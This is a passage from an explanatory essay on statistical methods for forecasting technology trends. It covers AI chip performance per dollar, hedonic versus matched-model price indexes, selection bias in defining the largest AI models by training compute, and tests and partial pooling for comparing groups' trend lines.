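| Nvidia H20 | 0.31 | no sales | 10% | 0% |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 70% | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | no sales | 1.76 | 0% | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | no sales | 2.33 | 0% | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.21 | 4.38 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | no sales | 5.88 | 0% | 3% |
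| Other | 1.57 | 2.42 | 19% | 15% |
| All chips | 0.98 | 2.32 | 100% | 100% |

The average rose 2.4-fold in 18 months, while the H100/H200 line rose by 12%. Almost all of the increase came from buyers switching chips. Most of them moved to Blackwell, but the end of H20 sales also raised the average a little, because the H20 offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

Even that 12% largely reflects an assumption about prices. Epoch AI set the H100/H200 price at $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, which accounts for about 8 percentage points. The rest comes from general inflation, which lowers the real value of a fixed dollar price. Every other chip has one fixed price for all quarters, based on what buyers paid when it began shipping in volume, so the small rises in the GB200 and Trainium2 lines come only from inflation. If sellers later cut their prices, the data omit some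 real improvement within chips and overstate the effect of the changing mix.

The "Other" line moves much more because of a composition effect inside the group, as buyers shifted their spending among its chips. The group includes AMD and Huawei chips, older Nvidia chips, and all of Google's chips except the v6e. The line fell from 1.75 at the end of 2024 to 1.30 two quarters later, then rose to 2.42. With fixed prices, none of the chips can have become worse or much better.

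### What three readers should take from it

A company buying chips needs to know the performance per dollar of the products it can get, at the prices it would pay. A company that bought H100s in mid-2024 and GB300s at the end of 2025 saw its performance per dollar rise 2.6-fold, while one that kept buying H100s gained 12%. Neither figure is the market average, and the best values in the table may not be available to buyers. Google and Amazon make chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch AI used what they pay their manufacturing partners. An outside customer would likely pay more. Buyers also need to check performance on their own workloads, because the series uses peak figures from specification sheets.

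A chip engineer who wants to know how fast designs improve should compare chip models and ignore both how many were sold and their prices, which include the seller's profit margin. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016. It costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high, which is also growth of about 49% a year over the roughly nine years between them. The match with the purchase series is partly luck, because a purchase series ending in mid-2024 would have shown almost no growth. But it suggests that the burst in 2025 was ordinary progress between generations reaching buyers all at once, rather than a permanent acceleration.

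A forecast of total computing power needs to include the effect of the changing mix. The total sold in a quarter is spending multiplied by average performance per dollar. Between the two quarters in the table, spending rose 2.2-fold, from $26.9 billion to $60.1 billion, and the computing power sold rose 5.3-fold. A forecaster who had predicted spending perfectly in mid-2024 but assumed that performance per dollar would follow the H100/H200 line would have forecast less than half the actual total.

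Projecting the average forward is riskier. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips already accounted for 79% of spending. If every dollar had gone to the GB300, the average would have been 2.33 instead of 2.32. The move from the H100 to Blackwell could therefore barely raise the average further, and more growth would have to come from new chips, lower prices or a larger share for Google's and Amazon's chips. The series also measures sales, so a forecast of the computing power in operation needs separate assumptions about delays in installing new chips and how quickly old ones wear out.

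### Price indexes that take out the mix

Economists who measure inflation also have to decide what to do about a changing mix, since shoppers who switch to costlier products raise the average price paid. A matched-model index leaves such switches out in three steps:

1. List the models on sale in both of two consecutive periods.
2. Calculate each model's price change and average the changes, weighted by sales if those data exist.
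3. Repeat for the next pair of periods and multiply the results together.

A matched-model index leaves out a new model until its second period, because the model has no earlier price to compare. This removes changes in the mix, but it also removes any gain from new models being better value than old ones. With Epoch AI's data, the index would show performance per dollar rising by no more than 12% between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, because no single chip improved by more than that. This would be correct for the chips being compared, but nearly useless for estimating how much computing power buyers got.

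A hedonic index handles new models by estimating what a given level of performance costs in each period. The simplest version fits one regression to the prices from two years:

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(performance) + *d* × *D* + error

Here *D* is 0 for prices from the first year and 1 for prices from the second, and ln is the natural logarithm. The coefficient *b* measures how much more buyers pay for faster chips. The coefficient *d* is the change in log price at equal performance, so the price in the second year is e^*d* times the price in the first. As with the matched-model index, the analyst repeats this for each pair of years and multiplies the results.

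A hypothetical market shows how far the methods can disagree. In year 1, a company launches a chip with a performance of 100 for $100 and one with a performance of 200 for $200. In year 2, it keeps selling both at the same prices and adds a chip with a performance of 200 for $100 and one with a performance of 400 for $200.

| Method | Prices used | Change in price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched-model | Chips sold in both years | 0% |
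| Hedonic | All chips on sale | −19% |
| Hedonic | New chips only | −50% |

Each new chip offers twice the performance for the same money, so the last row is right for anyone buying new chips. The hedonic index using all chips is closer to that row than the matched-model index is, but it gives the overpriced old chips, which few people would still buy, as much weight as the new ones. Weighting chips by sales could correct this. Without sales figures, using only recently launched chips is a reasonable substitute.

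### The apparent slowdown in microprocessor prices

Something very similar happened to the official US Producer Price Index for microprocessors, the main chips in ordinary computers. After falling steeply for years, it almost stopped falling around 2010. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, traced the slowdown to a change in the list prices of Intel, the dominant maker. Every desktop chip that Intel launched in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2012 did. The index was a matched-model index, so it barely fell once existing chips stopped getting cheaper.

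Byrne and colleagues instead built hedonic indexes, measuring performance by scores on a standard set of computing tasks. Their preferred index uses only prices from each chip's first four quarters on sale. Between 2009 and 2013, the yearly values of *d* were −0.44, −1.03, −0.45 and −0.25, so prices at equal performance fell to 65%, 36%, 64% and 78% of the previous year's level. By 2013, they were 11% of their 2009 level, an average fall of 42% a year.

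| Average yearly price change | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official matched-model index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, first four quarters | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics | −41% | −18% | −14% |

All the methods roughly agreed while Intel was still cutting the prices of old chips, but they diverged once improvements came mainly through new models. A matched-model index that Byrne and colleagues calculated for just the chips with performance scores fell by only 5% a year from 2009 to 2013, so the choice of chips doesn't explain the difference.

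A simpler check supports them. List prices of newly launched chips with scores fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, even before adjusting for their rising performance. Some of that decline may itself be a composition effect, since chips without scores became only slightly cheaper. But the average launch price of all Intel's desktop chips still roughly halved between 2000–2004 and 2010–2013, so slower progress is unlikely to explain why the index had nearly stopped falling.

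It is unclear why the list prices became so rigid. Intel may have stopped cutting prices on older chips, or it may have offered large customers discounts that the lists didn't show. Either possibility makes old chips' list prices a poor guide to what most buyers paid, so Byrne and colleagues prefer prices from early in a chip's life. The same caution applies to Epoch AI's fixed prices.

Hedonic indexes also have a weakness, because their results depend on how the analyst measures quality. The last row of the table uses technical characteristics such as clock speed, number of cores and memory. Clock speeds stopped rising after 2004 because the chips ran too hot, and Intel found other ways to raise performance that the regression largely failed to capture. Flamm defends the use of characteristics in *Measuring Moore's Law*, which finds that a small set of them explains 99% of the variation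 in benchmark performance across processors. The right characteristics may therefore work well, but an analyst who uses direct performance scores doesn't have to find them.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since changed the official index. *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* describes hedonic models for desktop, notebook and server processors, with a further correction from January 2024. Adams and Sawyer (2024) found in a bureau working paper, *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, that microprocessor prices still change mostly when new products replace old ones. They also found that simple models with a variable for each period, like the one above, have an advantage for samples as small as those available, though they may be more biased than complex models.

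A forecaster estimating when a given level of performance will become affordable needs the hedonic price index, which fell 42% a year at equal performance. Estimating how fast a $300 chip will be in five years requires the growth of performance at a constant price, which is *−d*/*b* in log terms. From 2009 to 2013, *b* averaged about 2.7, meaning that a chip with 10% more performance cost nearly 30% more, so performance at a constant price grew about 23% a year. Inverting the price index would give 72% a year because it ignores the premium on faster chips.

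## Dividing systems into groups without creating the result

A bad method of grouping systems can create the pattern the analyst wanted to test for. If the analyst draws a line through a single cloud of points and calls the points above it a separate class, the two classes will be at different levels even if all the systems are of one kind.

### Labels that exist before the measurement

The safest labels use facts people knew before measuring the plotted quantity, such as a model's developer, a system's purpose or a chip's class in its maker's catalog. A forecaster can give such a label to a system that doesn't exist yet. A system far above its group's trend also keeps its label, so the labeling doesn't reduce the group's scatter.

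A label known in advance can still group unlike systems together. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) sorted AI models by purpose. Between 2009 and 2022, training compute doubled every 6.0 months for 25 vision models and every 4.8 months for 36 language models. They found no consistent trend for 13 game-playing systems, with a 95% interval for growth of 0.0 to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. They suggest that different games may be different fields.

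In their main analysis, they instead labeled a model "large-scale" if its training compute was far above that of other models from the same time, so the plotted quantity determined the group. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome.

### What a cut through the points does

A system's error is its distance above or below the true trend. Least squares gives the right slope on average if the errors average zero at every date. Ohio State University's *selection models* explains, for a closely related problem, that cutting off the lower tail of the errors moves their average away from zero. If that shift changes over time, the fitted slope is wrong.

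An example with a fixed floor shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true trend rises by 0.5 OOMs a year, systems are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1 OOM, and the analyst keeps only systems above a floor that the trend crosses in year 4.

| Year | Trend, relative to the floor | Share of systems above the floor | Average of those systems, relative to the floor |
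| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2.0 OOMs | 2% | +0.37 OOMs |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | +0.80 OOMs |
| 8 | +2.0 OOMs | 98% | +2.06 OOMs |

The technology improved by 4 OOMs, but the average of the selected systems rose by only 1.7 OOMs, because only unusually large systems were above the floor in year 0, while almost all systems were in year 8. Improvement among the selected systems also appears to speed up, from 0.11 OOMs a year in the first half to 0.31 in the second, although the true rate was constant.

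Limiting a sample to outcomes below a ceiling can also flatten a slope. The encyclopedia entry *Sample Selection Bias* describes a 1977 study by Hausman and Wise of how education affects income among people earning less than $15,000. The income ceiling biased the estimated effect of education downward. The entry adds that selection can bias an estimate in either direction.

A cut parallel to the trend does less harm to the slope, because it removes the same part of the distribution at every date, but it creates a gap between the groups' averages. Cutting a single population 0.76 standard deviations above its trend, the threshold Sevilla and colleagues used, puts the top 22% of systems in the upper group. Those systems average 1.34 standard deviations above the trend and the rest average 0.38 below it, a gap of 1.72. The scatter within each group also shrinks, to 0.48 standard deviations in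 the upper group and 0.75 in the lower.

Two parallel lines would therefore explain about half of the variance that a single line leaves unexplained. With 100 systems, an F test comparing one line with two would give a value of about 100, far above the threshold of 4 for significance at the 5% level. But the test assumes that the labels are independent of the errors, and here the labels were assigned based on the errors.

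### Rising records in a field that isn't growing

Picking the best system of each year is also selection on the outcome, and it can produce a rising line when nothing is improving. Suppose every year's log values come from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. The expected maximum of *n* systems, in standard deviations above the mean, is

*E*(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* *φ*(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

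where *φ* is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a system falls below *x*. For the maximum to be at *x*, one of the *n* systems has to land there and the other *n* − 1 have to fall below it.

A table from the University of Washington gives an expected maximum of 1.54 for 10 systems and 1.87 for 20. John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest values as 4.50 for 50 systems and 5.02 for 100. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the expected maximum is half that distance, or 2.25 and 2.51.

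If yearly entries grow from 10 to 100, the expected maximum rises by about 0.97 OOMs, or a factor of 9. Over ten years, that looks like growth of 25% a year. The gain in OOMs is proportional to the standard deviation, so it would double if the standard deviation were 2 OOMs.

Whether to count this rise depends on what the forecast is for. Someone forecasting the largest system of a future year should count it if more developers are entering the field, because more attempts produce a larger maximum. The forecast then needs a separate projection of the number of entries, since each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Going from 100 entries to 1,000 adds only about 0.7 OOMs.

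A forecast of what a typical developer will build should leave out the rise. So should any other forecast if the number of entries grew only because the database's editors searched harder. Counting ten variants of one model as ten entries would also overstate the effect, because they are not independent attempts.

An all-time record rises even if the number of new entries each year stays constant. With ten systems a year and no growth, the expected record is 1.54 after one year and 2.51 after ten, because by then it is the best of 100 systems.

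### Four ways to define the largest models

Researchers have used several rules to pick out the largest AI models, and all those below sort models by training compute.

Sevilla and colleagues first judged from the plot which models stood apart, then chose a threshold that would select those models automatically. For each model, they compared the logarithm of its training compute with the average for models published within two years of it. From 2016 on, they called a model large-scale if it was at least 0.76 standard deviations above that average. Models published later can change the average, so a model's label may change after its release.

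Sevilla and colleagues also tried lower thresholds. At 0.76, the 20 large-scale models of 2016–2022 had a doubling time of 10.3 months. At 0.6, there were 26 models with a doubling time of 10.7 months, and at 0.54, there were 32 with a doubling time of 11.6 months. They call these differences small, which is fair given that the 95% interval for the 10.3-month figure runs from 7.6 to 21.9 months. But all three thresholds divide the same data by the same method, so comparing them can't show that large-scale models are a separate kind. Whether they are is part of a wider dispute over how compute has grown.

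Sevilla and colleagues are not confident in the distinction, and they list 13 models that could reasonably belong to either group. They argue for a separate group because companies began to spend far more on some projects than would be expected from earlier trends. Grouping models by project budget would be better than grouping them by compute, because a company sets the budget before it trains the model. But Sevilla and colleagues had only rough cost estimates, and they say it is hard to tell without inside knowledge whether these projects were really different.

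A second rule keeps only record-setters, the models that used more compute than any before them. Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting lines to these, because outliers are likely to dominate. There were only seven record-setters between 2016 and 2022 when AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems DeepMind built to play the board game Go, were included. Excluding them raised the number to nine, because later models that had used less compute than those two now counted as records. The share of variance that the fitted line explained rose from 66% to 93%. A 2023 analysis by Lohn used a looser version of this rule that included models within 10% of the previous record, but a single huge model still raises the threshold for every model after it.

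The third rule is a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* now uses "large-scale" for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations), so the term no longer means what it meant in 2022. A fixed threshold suits regulators because developers can work out in advance whether a planned model will cross it. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP.

But the kind of model in the group changes as the field grows. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, count 2 models above 10^23 FLOP for 2020, 9 for 2021, 29 for 2022 and 54 for 2023. The number within a factor of ten of the largest model so far was 7, 19, 16 and 11 for the same years, so it did not rise steadily. A line fitted to all models above 10^23 FLOP would have the same problem as the fixed floor in the table, because it would mix exceptional early models with increasingly ordinary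 later ones.

The fourth rule is the running top *N*. Since 2024, Epoch AI has classed a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Unlike the 2022 label, this label doesn't change after release.

### The same data under two rules

In 2024, Epoch AI applied both its new rule and the old 0.76 threshold to notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counts as notable if it set a record on a recognized benchmark, received over 1,000 citations, was historically important or had many users.

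| Models included | Growth per year | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All notable models | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| At least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of their time | 3.7x | 3.4x to 4.0x |
| Top 10 at release | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |

The last two rows both describe the largest models of their time, but their intervals don't overlap. Over five years, the old rule's trend gives growth of about 700 times, and the top-ten trend gives about 4,200 times.

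The old rule sets its threshold relative to the average notable model, so its slope can't differ much from the overall slope unless the spread of the data changes. The top-ten rule doesn't have this constraint. Over the whole period, the gap between a trend of 5.3x a year and one of 4.1x grows by a factor of about 40. Some of that gap may be real, because a few companies began to spend much more than everyone else. Some of it probably comes from the growing number of entries. The 2022 dataset had 20 models for 2010–2016 and 79 for 2016–2022. With so few early models, an ordinary one could easily make the top ten, but later only an extreme one could.

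Selection also made the trend look tidier. When Epoch AI used a fitted line to predict models left out of the fit, the average squared error was 3.27 for all notable models and 0.74 for the top ten, so the typical error was less than half as large for the top ten. Discarding most of the small models is expected to tighten the fit, and the smaller error doesn't mean that a forecaster can predict the next notable model that precisely.

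### Why agreement across *N* proves little

Epoch AI checked whether the choice of ten mattered by trying every *N* from 5 to 20. The slopes ranged only from 5.15x a year (top 11) to 5.44x (top 17), and it concluded that the trend is not sensitive to *N*. Whether the frontier is defined as ten models or fifteen therefore makes little difference, but the check doesn't show that ranking models by compute is harmless.

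These 16 slopes are far from independent, since every model in the top five is also in the top 20. They also share whatever bias the ranking creates. Suppose a field has no growth and a standard deviation of 1 OOM, and the total number of systems ever released rises from 100 to 1,000. The expected level of the fifth-largest system then rises by about 0.9 OOMs, the tenth-largest by 1.0 and the 20th-largest by 1.2. An analyst comparing the three would find roughly similar growth rates, even though the true rate is zero.

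The bias in real compute data is likely smaller relative to the trend, because compute grows so fast that a new model competes mainly with those of the last year or two. Measuring the bias requires a different kind of rule, not just a different *N*. The old rule gave 3.7x, well below the range from 5.15x to 5.44x.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) made that kind of comparison for training costs in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They started with 276 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. The top-ten rule left 45, whose costs grew 2.4x a year. They ranked models by compute and plotted cost, but compute largely determines cost, so this is still close to selecting on the outcome.

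Cottier and colleagues then tried three other selection rules. Most gave similar results, but keeping the 20% of models furthest above the compute trend produced a flatter cost trend. They attribute this to an artificially flat lower cutoff, which excluded many earlier models. They prefer the top ten because it depends only on whether the database contains the frontier models. Adding 100 small models to a database leaves its top ten unchanged but extends its top 20% to lower-ranked models.

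An analyst can also avoid choosing a top group by using quantile regression, which Koenker and Hallock (2001) describe in *Quantile Regression*. The method can use every system in the data to fit a line to, say, the 90th percentile at each date. It penalizes a point above the line nine times as heavily as a point the same distance below it, so about a tenth of the points end up above the line. Wenz (2019), in *What Quantile Regression Does and Doesn't Do*, warns against the common mistake of thinking that the method describes quantiles of the whole sample. Here, the line shows the 90th percentile among systems of the same date, not among all systems ever released. It is still as exposed as the top-20% rule to a change in how many small models the database includes.

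### Small models that come and go

Uneven coverage can also change the slope of a line fitted to every system. Sevilla and colleagues point out that if a database misses the same share of small models in every year, adding them would lower the line without changing its slope. But little-known systems from recent years are easier to find than those from decades ago, so a more thorough search would add mostly recent small models and flatten the long-run trend.

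The earlier formula for the mix gives the size of the effect. Suppose small models are 2 OOMs below the others, and their share of a database rises from 20% to 50% over ten years because the editors search more widely. This lowers the average log value by 0.6 OOMs and the slope by 0.06 OOMs a year, even though no developer has changed anything.

The newest data, by contrast, often include too few small models. Kumar and Manning found few small models in the 2024 entries of Epoch AI's database, which runs some months behind releases, and left that year out of their fit. In the same example, a final year with no small models would have an average 1 OOM too high. That one point would add about 0.05 OOMs a year to the slope of a line fitted to ten yearly averages.

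The criteria for including a system in a dataset can depend on the outcome being measured. By 2025, Epoch AI counted any model that cost more than $1 million to develop as notable, while cheaper models still had to be well cited, be widely used or set a record. As more models pass $1 million, this criterion adds more large models for recent years than for early ones, which tends to steepen the trend.

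### Forming groups in practice

The analyst should write down the groups, and how to handle borderline cases, before plotting the outcome. Trying ten labels and keeping the one that gives the most striking lines can still create the result, even if every label was known in advance. If the plot has already suggested a grouping, the analyst can test it fairly on later releases, for instance by fixing a threshold chosen on data up to 2022 and checking whether models released since then still fall into two bands.

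Some forecasts, such as those of the frontier, need groups defined by outcome. The analyst can then simulate a single trend with the same release dates and scatter, apply the selection rule to the simulated systems, and measure the resulting slope. For confidence intervals, the analyst should repeat the selection in every resample of the full data, because an interval calculated only from the selected systems ignores the uncertainty about which systems are selected.

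A report of a growth rate should include results under at least one other kind of selection rule, as well as under different settings of the same rule. For compute from 2010 to 2024, "3.7x to 5.3x a year, depending on the definition of the largest models" is more informative than 5.3x with an interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. The report should also state the selection rule next to the number, because a reader forecasting all notable models should use neither end of that range.

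Finer groups mix fewer unlike systems, but their slopes soon become too uncertain to use. If log values scatter by 1 OOM around the trend and a group has one release a year, the 95% interval for its slope is about ±0.25 OOMs a year after ten releases and ±1 OOM a year after five. When Epoch AI searched for dates at which growth changed, it ruled out any date that left fewer than ten models on one side, and ten is a sensible minimum for groups too. Epoch AI also fitted a line to five models, the flagships of OpenAI's GPT series, and got growth of 10.9x a year with a 90% interval from 4.0x to 62.6x, which means a doubling time of anywhere from two to six months. It preferred the trend for all of OpenAI's top models, which was 5.3x a year.

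## Testing whether groups share a line

Once each system has a label that doesn't depend on the plotted outcome, the analyst can check whether the groups follow different lines. Three plots should come before any formal test:

1. Color the points by group. The plot shows whether the groups form separate bands, whether each band is roughly straight, and whether the groups appear in the same years. If they never overlap in time, any comparison at a single date relies on extending a line beyond its data.
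2. Plot each group's share of the systems released each year. If the shares stay level, a gap between parallel groups has no effect on the pooled slope.
3. Fit one line to everything and plot the residuals, the vertical distances from the line, in the same colors.

The third plot can show trends within groups that the pooled line does not show. In the earlier example with eight systems, the pooled line rises by 0.32 OOMs a year, while groups A and B each rise by 0.1. The residuals therefore fall within each group, from +0.06 to −0.61 in A and from +0.61 to −0.06 in B. Without colors, the plot would show no linear trend, because least squares always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the date.

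### Three models and the F statistic

The next step is to fit three models of increasing flexibility. As before, *y* is the log value, *t* is the date, *e* is the error, and *D* is 1 for group B and 0 for group A.

| Model | Equation | Coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One line | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *e* | 2 |
| Parallel lines | *y* = *a* + *βt* + *γD* + *e* | 3 |
| Separate lines | *y* = *a* + *βt* + *γD* + *δDt* + *e* | 4 |

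The coefficient *γ* is the gap between the groups, and *δ* is the difference between their slopes. With separate lines, the gap changes over time, and *γ* is its size when *t* is zero. It helps to count *t* from the middle of the data, because if *t* were the calendar year, *γ* would be the gap in year zero.

Alvord's *Two Group Straight Line ANCOVA* adds a fourth model, in which the groups have different slopes but the same value at *t* = 0. For trend lines, this model makes sense only if the groups split from a common ancestor at a known date and the analyst measures time from that date.

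A more flexible model always fits at least as well, so the question is whether it fits better than chance would allow. Let *RSS* be a model's residual sum of squares, *k* its number of coefficients and *n* the number of systems. The F statistic, which Penn State's *MLR Model Evaluation* derives for any pair of models where one is a special case of the other, is

*F* = [(*RSS*_small − *RSS*_large) / (*k*_large − *k*_small)] / [*RSS*_large / (*n* − *k*_large)]

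The numerator of *F* is the improvement in fit per added coefficient, and the denominator is an estimate of the variance of the errors. If the added coefficients fit only noise, *F* is usually near 1.

Suppose an analyst has 40 systems in two groups, and the three models leave residual sums of squares of 12, 6 and 5.6.

| Model | *RSS* | *n* − *k* | *F* against the row above | 5% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
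| One line | 12 | 38 | | |
| Parallel lines | 6 | 37 | 37 | 4.1 |
| Separate lines | 5.6 | 36 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

The step to parallel lines gives *F* = (12 − 6) / (6/37) = 37, far above the threshold. The step to separate slopes gives (6 − 5.6) / (5.6/36), or about 2.6, which is below it. Parallel lines are therefore enough to describe these data.

Alvord instead tests each simpler model directly against separate lines. A single shared line fails that test here too, with *F* = 20.6 against a threshold of 3.3 for two added coefficients. Economists often call this comparison a Chow test, after Chow's *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960), which also covers the case where the new group is too small for a line of its own. With a single new system, the analyst checks whether it falls inside the old line's prediction interval. For 20 systems spread evenly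 over ten years with a scatter of 0.4 OOMs, the 95% interval two years after the last release is about ±0.96 OOMs, so a new system would have to be above or below the line by a factor of about nine to fall outside it.

The pooled slope can be right even when *F* is large. If both groups in the example had two releases a year over the same ten years, their mean dates would be equal and the pooled slope would equal the common slope of the parallel lines. The F test would still detect the sixfold gap in level, but that gap would not bias the slope. The bias is the gap multiplied by the drift in the mix, as in the earlier formula for omitted-variable bias.

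### When the F test's assumptions fail

The F test requires errors that average zero at every date, are independent of one another and have the same variance in every group (Kutta and Dette, 2022, *Validating Approximate Slope Homogeneity in Large Panels*).

Technology data often violate independence because developers release several variants of one system. If the 40 systems were ten families of four near-identical variants released together, using one point per family would reduce the first *F* from 37 to 7. The gap between the groups would still be significant, but only narrowly, because the threshold would be 5.6.

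Unequal scatter is easier to handle. The analyst fits each group separately and divides the difference in slopes by √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors of the two slopes. Purdue University's *Dummy Variables In Regression* applies this to children's heights plotted against age. The slope was 16.0 (standard error 0.78) for children on a protein-rich diet and 8.7 (standard error 0.64) for those on a protein-poor diet. The difference of 7.3 has a standard error of 1.0, so the ratio is about 7, well above the cautious threshold of 2.2. Assuming equal scatter barely changes the result, because the two groups had similar error variances (5.8 and 4.6).

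### Why passing the test doesn't make slopes equal

An *F* below the threshold means only that the data are compatible with equal slopes, and they may be just as compatible with very different ones. If the 40 systems are spread evenly over ten years as above, an *F* of 2.6 corresponds to a slope difference of 0.07 OOMs a year, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.16. At the upper end of that interval, the two groups would move apart by a factor of nearly 40 in ten years.

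The test is less reliable with smaller samples. Alvord's worked example has five points in each group and slopes of 2.6 and 2.4. The *F* for separate slopes is only 0.33, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.65 to 1.05, so one slope could be well over a third steeper than the other. With five yearly releases per group and a scatter of 0.4 OOMs, the test would fail to detect the difference between true slopes of 0.2 and 0.6 about half the time.

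To show that slopes are nearly equal, an analyst has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of a factor of 2 over five years can accept a difference of 0.06 OOMs a year. The slopes then count as equal only if the whole interval for the difference lies between −0.06 and 0.06. In the example of 40 systems, it does not.

With plenty of data, a test can have the opposite problem and detect differences too small to matter. Kutta and Dette argue that perfectly equal slopes are rare if they exist at all. They simulated 50 units with 20 observations each and applied a standard test for equal slopes. The test rejected equality about half the time in a case where estimating one set of slopes for all units gave only a fifth of the mean squared error of estimating separate ones. It rejected equality almost always in a case where the shared slopes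 still gave only a little over half the error. They propose testing whether the variance of the slopes exceeds a chosen tolerance instead of whether it exceeds zero. But their test starts from the assumption that the slopes are nearly equal, so failing to reject that assumption doesn't prove it either.

For two groups of equal size and spread, a common slope has a smaller expected squared error than separate slopes if the true difference between the slopes is smaller than the standard error of the estimated difference. In the example, the estimated difference is 0.07 and its standard error is 0.043, so the true difference could be above or below 0.043, and it is unclear which approach would forecast better.

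### Partial pooling

Instead of choosing between a common slope and separate ones, the analyst can take a compromise for each group. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and they call the models that do it multilevel or hierarchical models. These models treat the groups' true slopes as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one, with mean *β* and standard deviation *τ*. If group *i* has an estimated slope *b*ᵢ with standard error *s*ᵢ, its partially pooled slope is

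*b*ᵢ* = *wb*ᵢ + (1 − *w*)*β*, where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*ᵢ²)

*Random Coefficient Panel Data Models* (Hsiao and Pesaran, 2004) gives the version for any number of coefficients. The weight *w* is close to 1 when a group has enough data to determine its own slope and close to 0 when it has very little.

Suppose the common slope is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the groups' true slopes vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, and two groups each have an estimated slope of 0.9.

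| | Small group | Large group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated slope | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Standard error | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Weight on its own slope | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Partially pooled slope | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The small group's partially pooled slope is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. This implies growth of about 800 times in five years, while the group's own slope of 0.9 implies over 30,000 times. Partial pooling also reduces the uncertainty. If *β* and *τ* are known, the standard deviation of the partially pooled slope is 1/√(1/*τ*² + 1/*s*ᵢ²), which is 0.09 for the small group instead of 0.2.

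Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, apply the method to a program for premature infants that ran at eight sites. In a later version, Gelman and colleagues cut one site's data from 138 children to a random 30 and refitted the model, which pulled that site's estimate much more strongly toward the overall estimate.

In practice *τ* is unknown. A simple way to estimate *τ*² is to take the variance of the groups' estimated slopes and subtract their average squared standard error, which is how much the estimates would vary from noise alone. For four groups with slopes of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 and standard errors of 0.15, the variance is 0.047 and the correction is 0.023. That leaves 0.024, so *τ* is about 0.16. If the difference is negative, analysts often set *τ* to zero, which gives every group the common slope.

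With only two groups, the estimate of *τ* depends on a single difference and is almost worthless, so the analyst has to take a plausible value from elsewhere, such as the variation in growth rates among similar technologies. Partial pooling also requires the groups to be exchangeable in Lindley and Novick's sense, which means that nothing known in advance marks one group as likely to grow faster. If there is such information, such as a new manufacturing process in one group, the model should include it, and that group's slope will then move toward the value expected for groups of its type.

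### Averaging slopes instead of pooling them

Economists face a similar choice when they estimate one relationship from many countries or companies. In 1995, Hashem Pesaran and Ron Smith proposed the mean group estimator, which fits each unit separately and takes the simple average of the slopes. *Estimation of nonstationary heterogeneous panels* (Blackburne and Frank, 2007) presents a command for the statistics program Stata that calculates both this average and the common slope of a model that gives each unit its own starting level.

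Pesaran and Smith studied dynamic models, in which this year's value depends partly on last year's. If this dependence is stronger in some countries than in others, but the analyst forces the same coefficient on all of them, each country's departure from that coefficient ends up in the error. Last year's value also reflects that departure, so the error and the explanatory variable are correlated. Hsiao and Pesaran explain that the pooled estimate stays wrong however many countries and years the data contain. The average of the separate country estimates does approach the true average, but only as both the number of countries and the number of years grow. With few years, each separate estimate is biased, and averaging does not remove the bias, which roughly halves each time the number of years doubles.

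A technology forecast has this problem if it predicts each generation's performance from the previous generation's and allows the relationship to differ between groups. An ordinary trend line doesn't have it, because its only explanatory variable is the date. Hsiao and Pesaran note that pooling also recovers the average slope when the explanatory variables are unaffected by the errors and the slopes vary independently of both.

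Independence often fails for technology, though. *Estimation of Average Effects in Short T Heterogeneous Panels* (Pesaran and Yang, 2023) shows that the common slope and the simple average of the units' slopes approach different values when a unit's slope is related to the spread of its explanatory variable. Newer kinds of system have shorter histories and may also be improving faster. In the earlier example, a ten-year group grew by 0.2 OOMs a year and a newer five-year group by 0.6, so the common slope was 0.24 while the simple average was 0.4.

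The simple average is less precise, because it gives a short, noisy series as much weight as a long one. In this example, with one release a year and a scatter of 0.4 OOMs, its standard error is 0.07, compared with 0.04 for the common slope. For cases where each unit has barely more observations than coefficients, Pesaran and Yang shrink the least reliable estimates before averaging.

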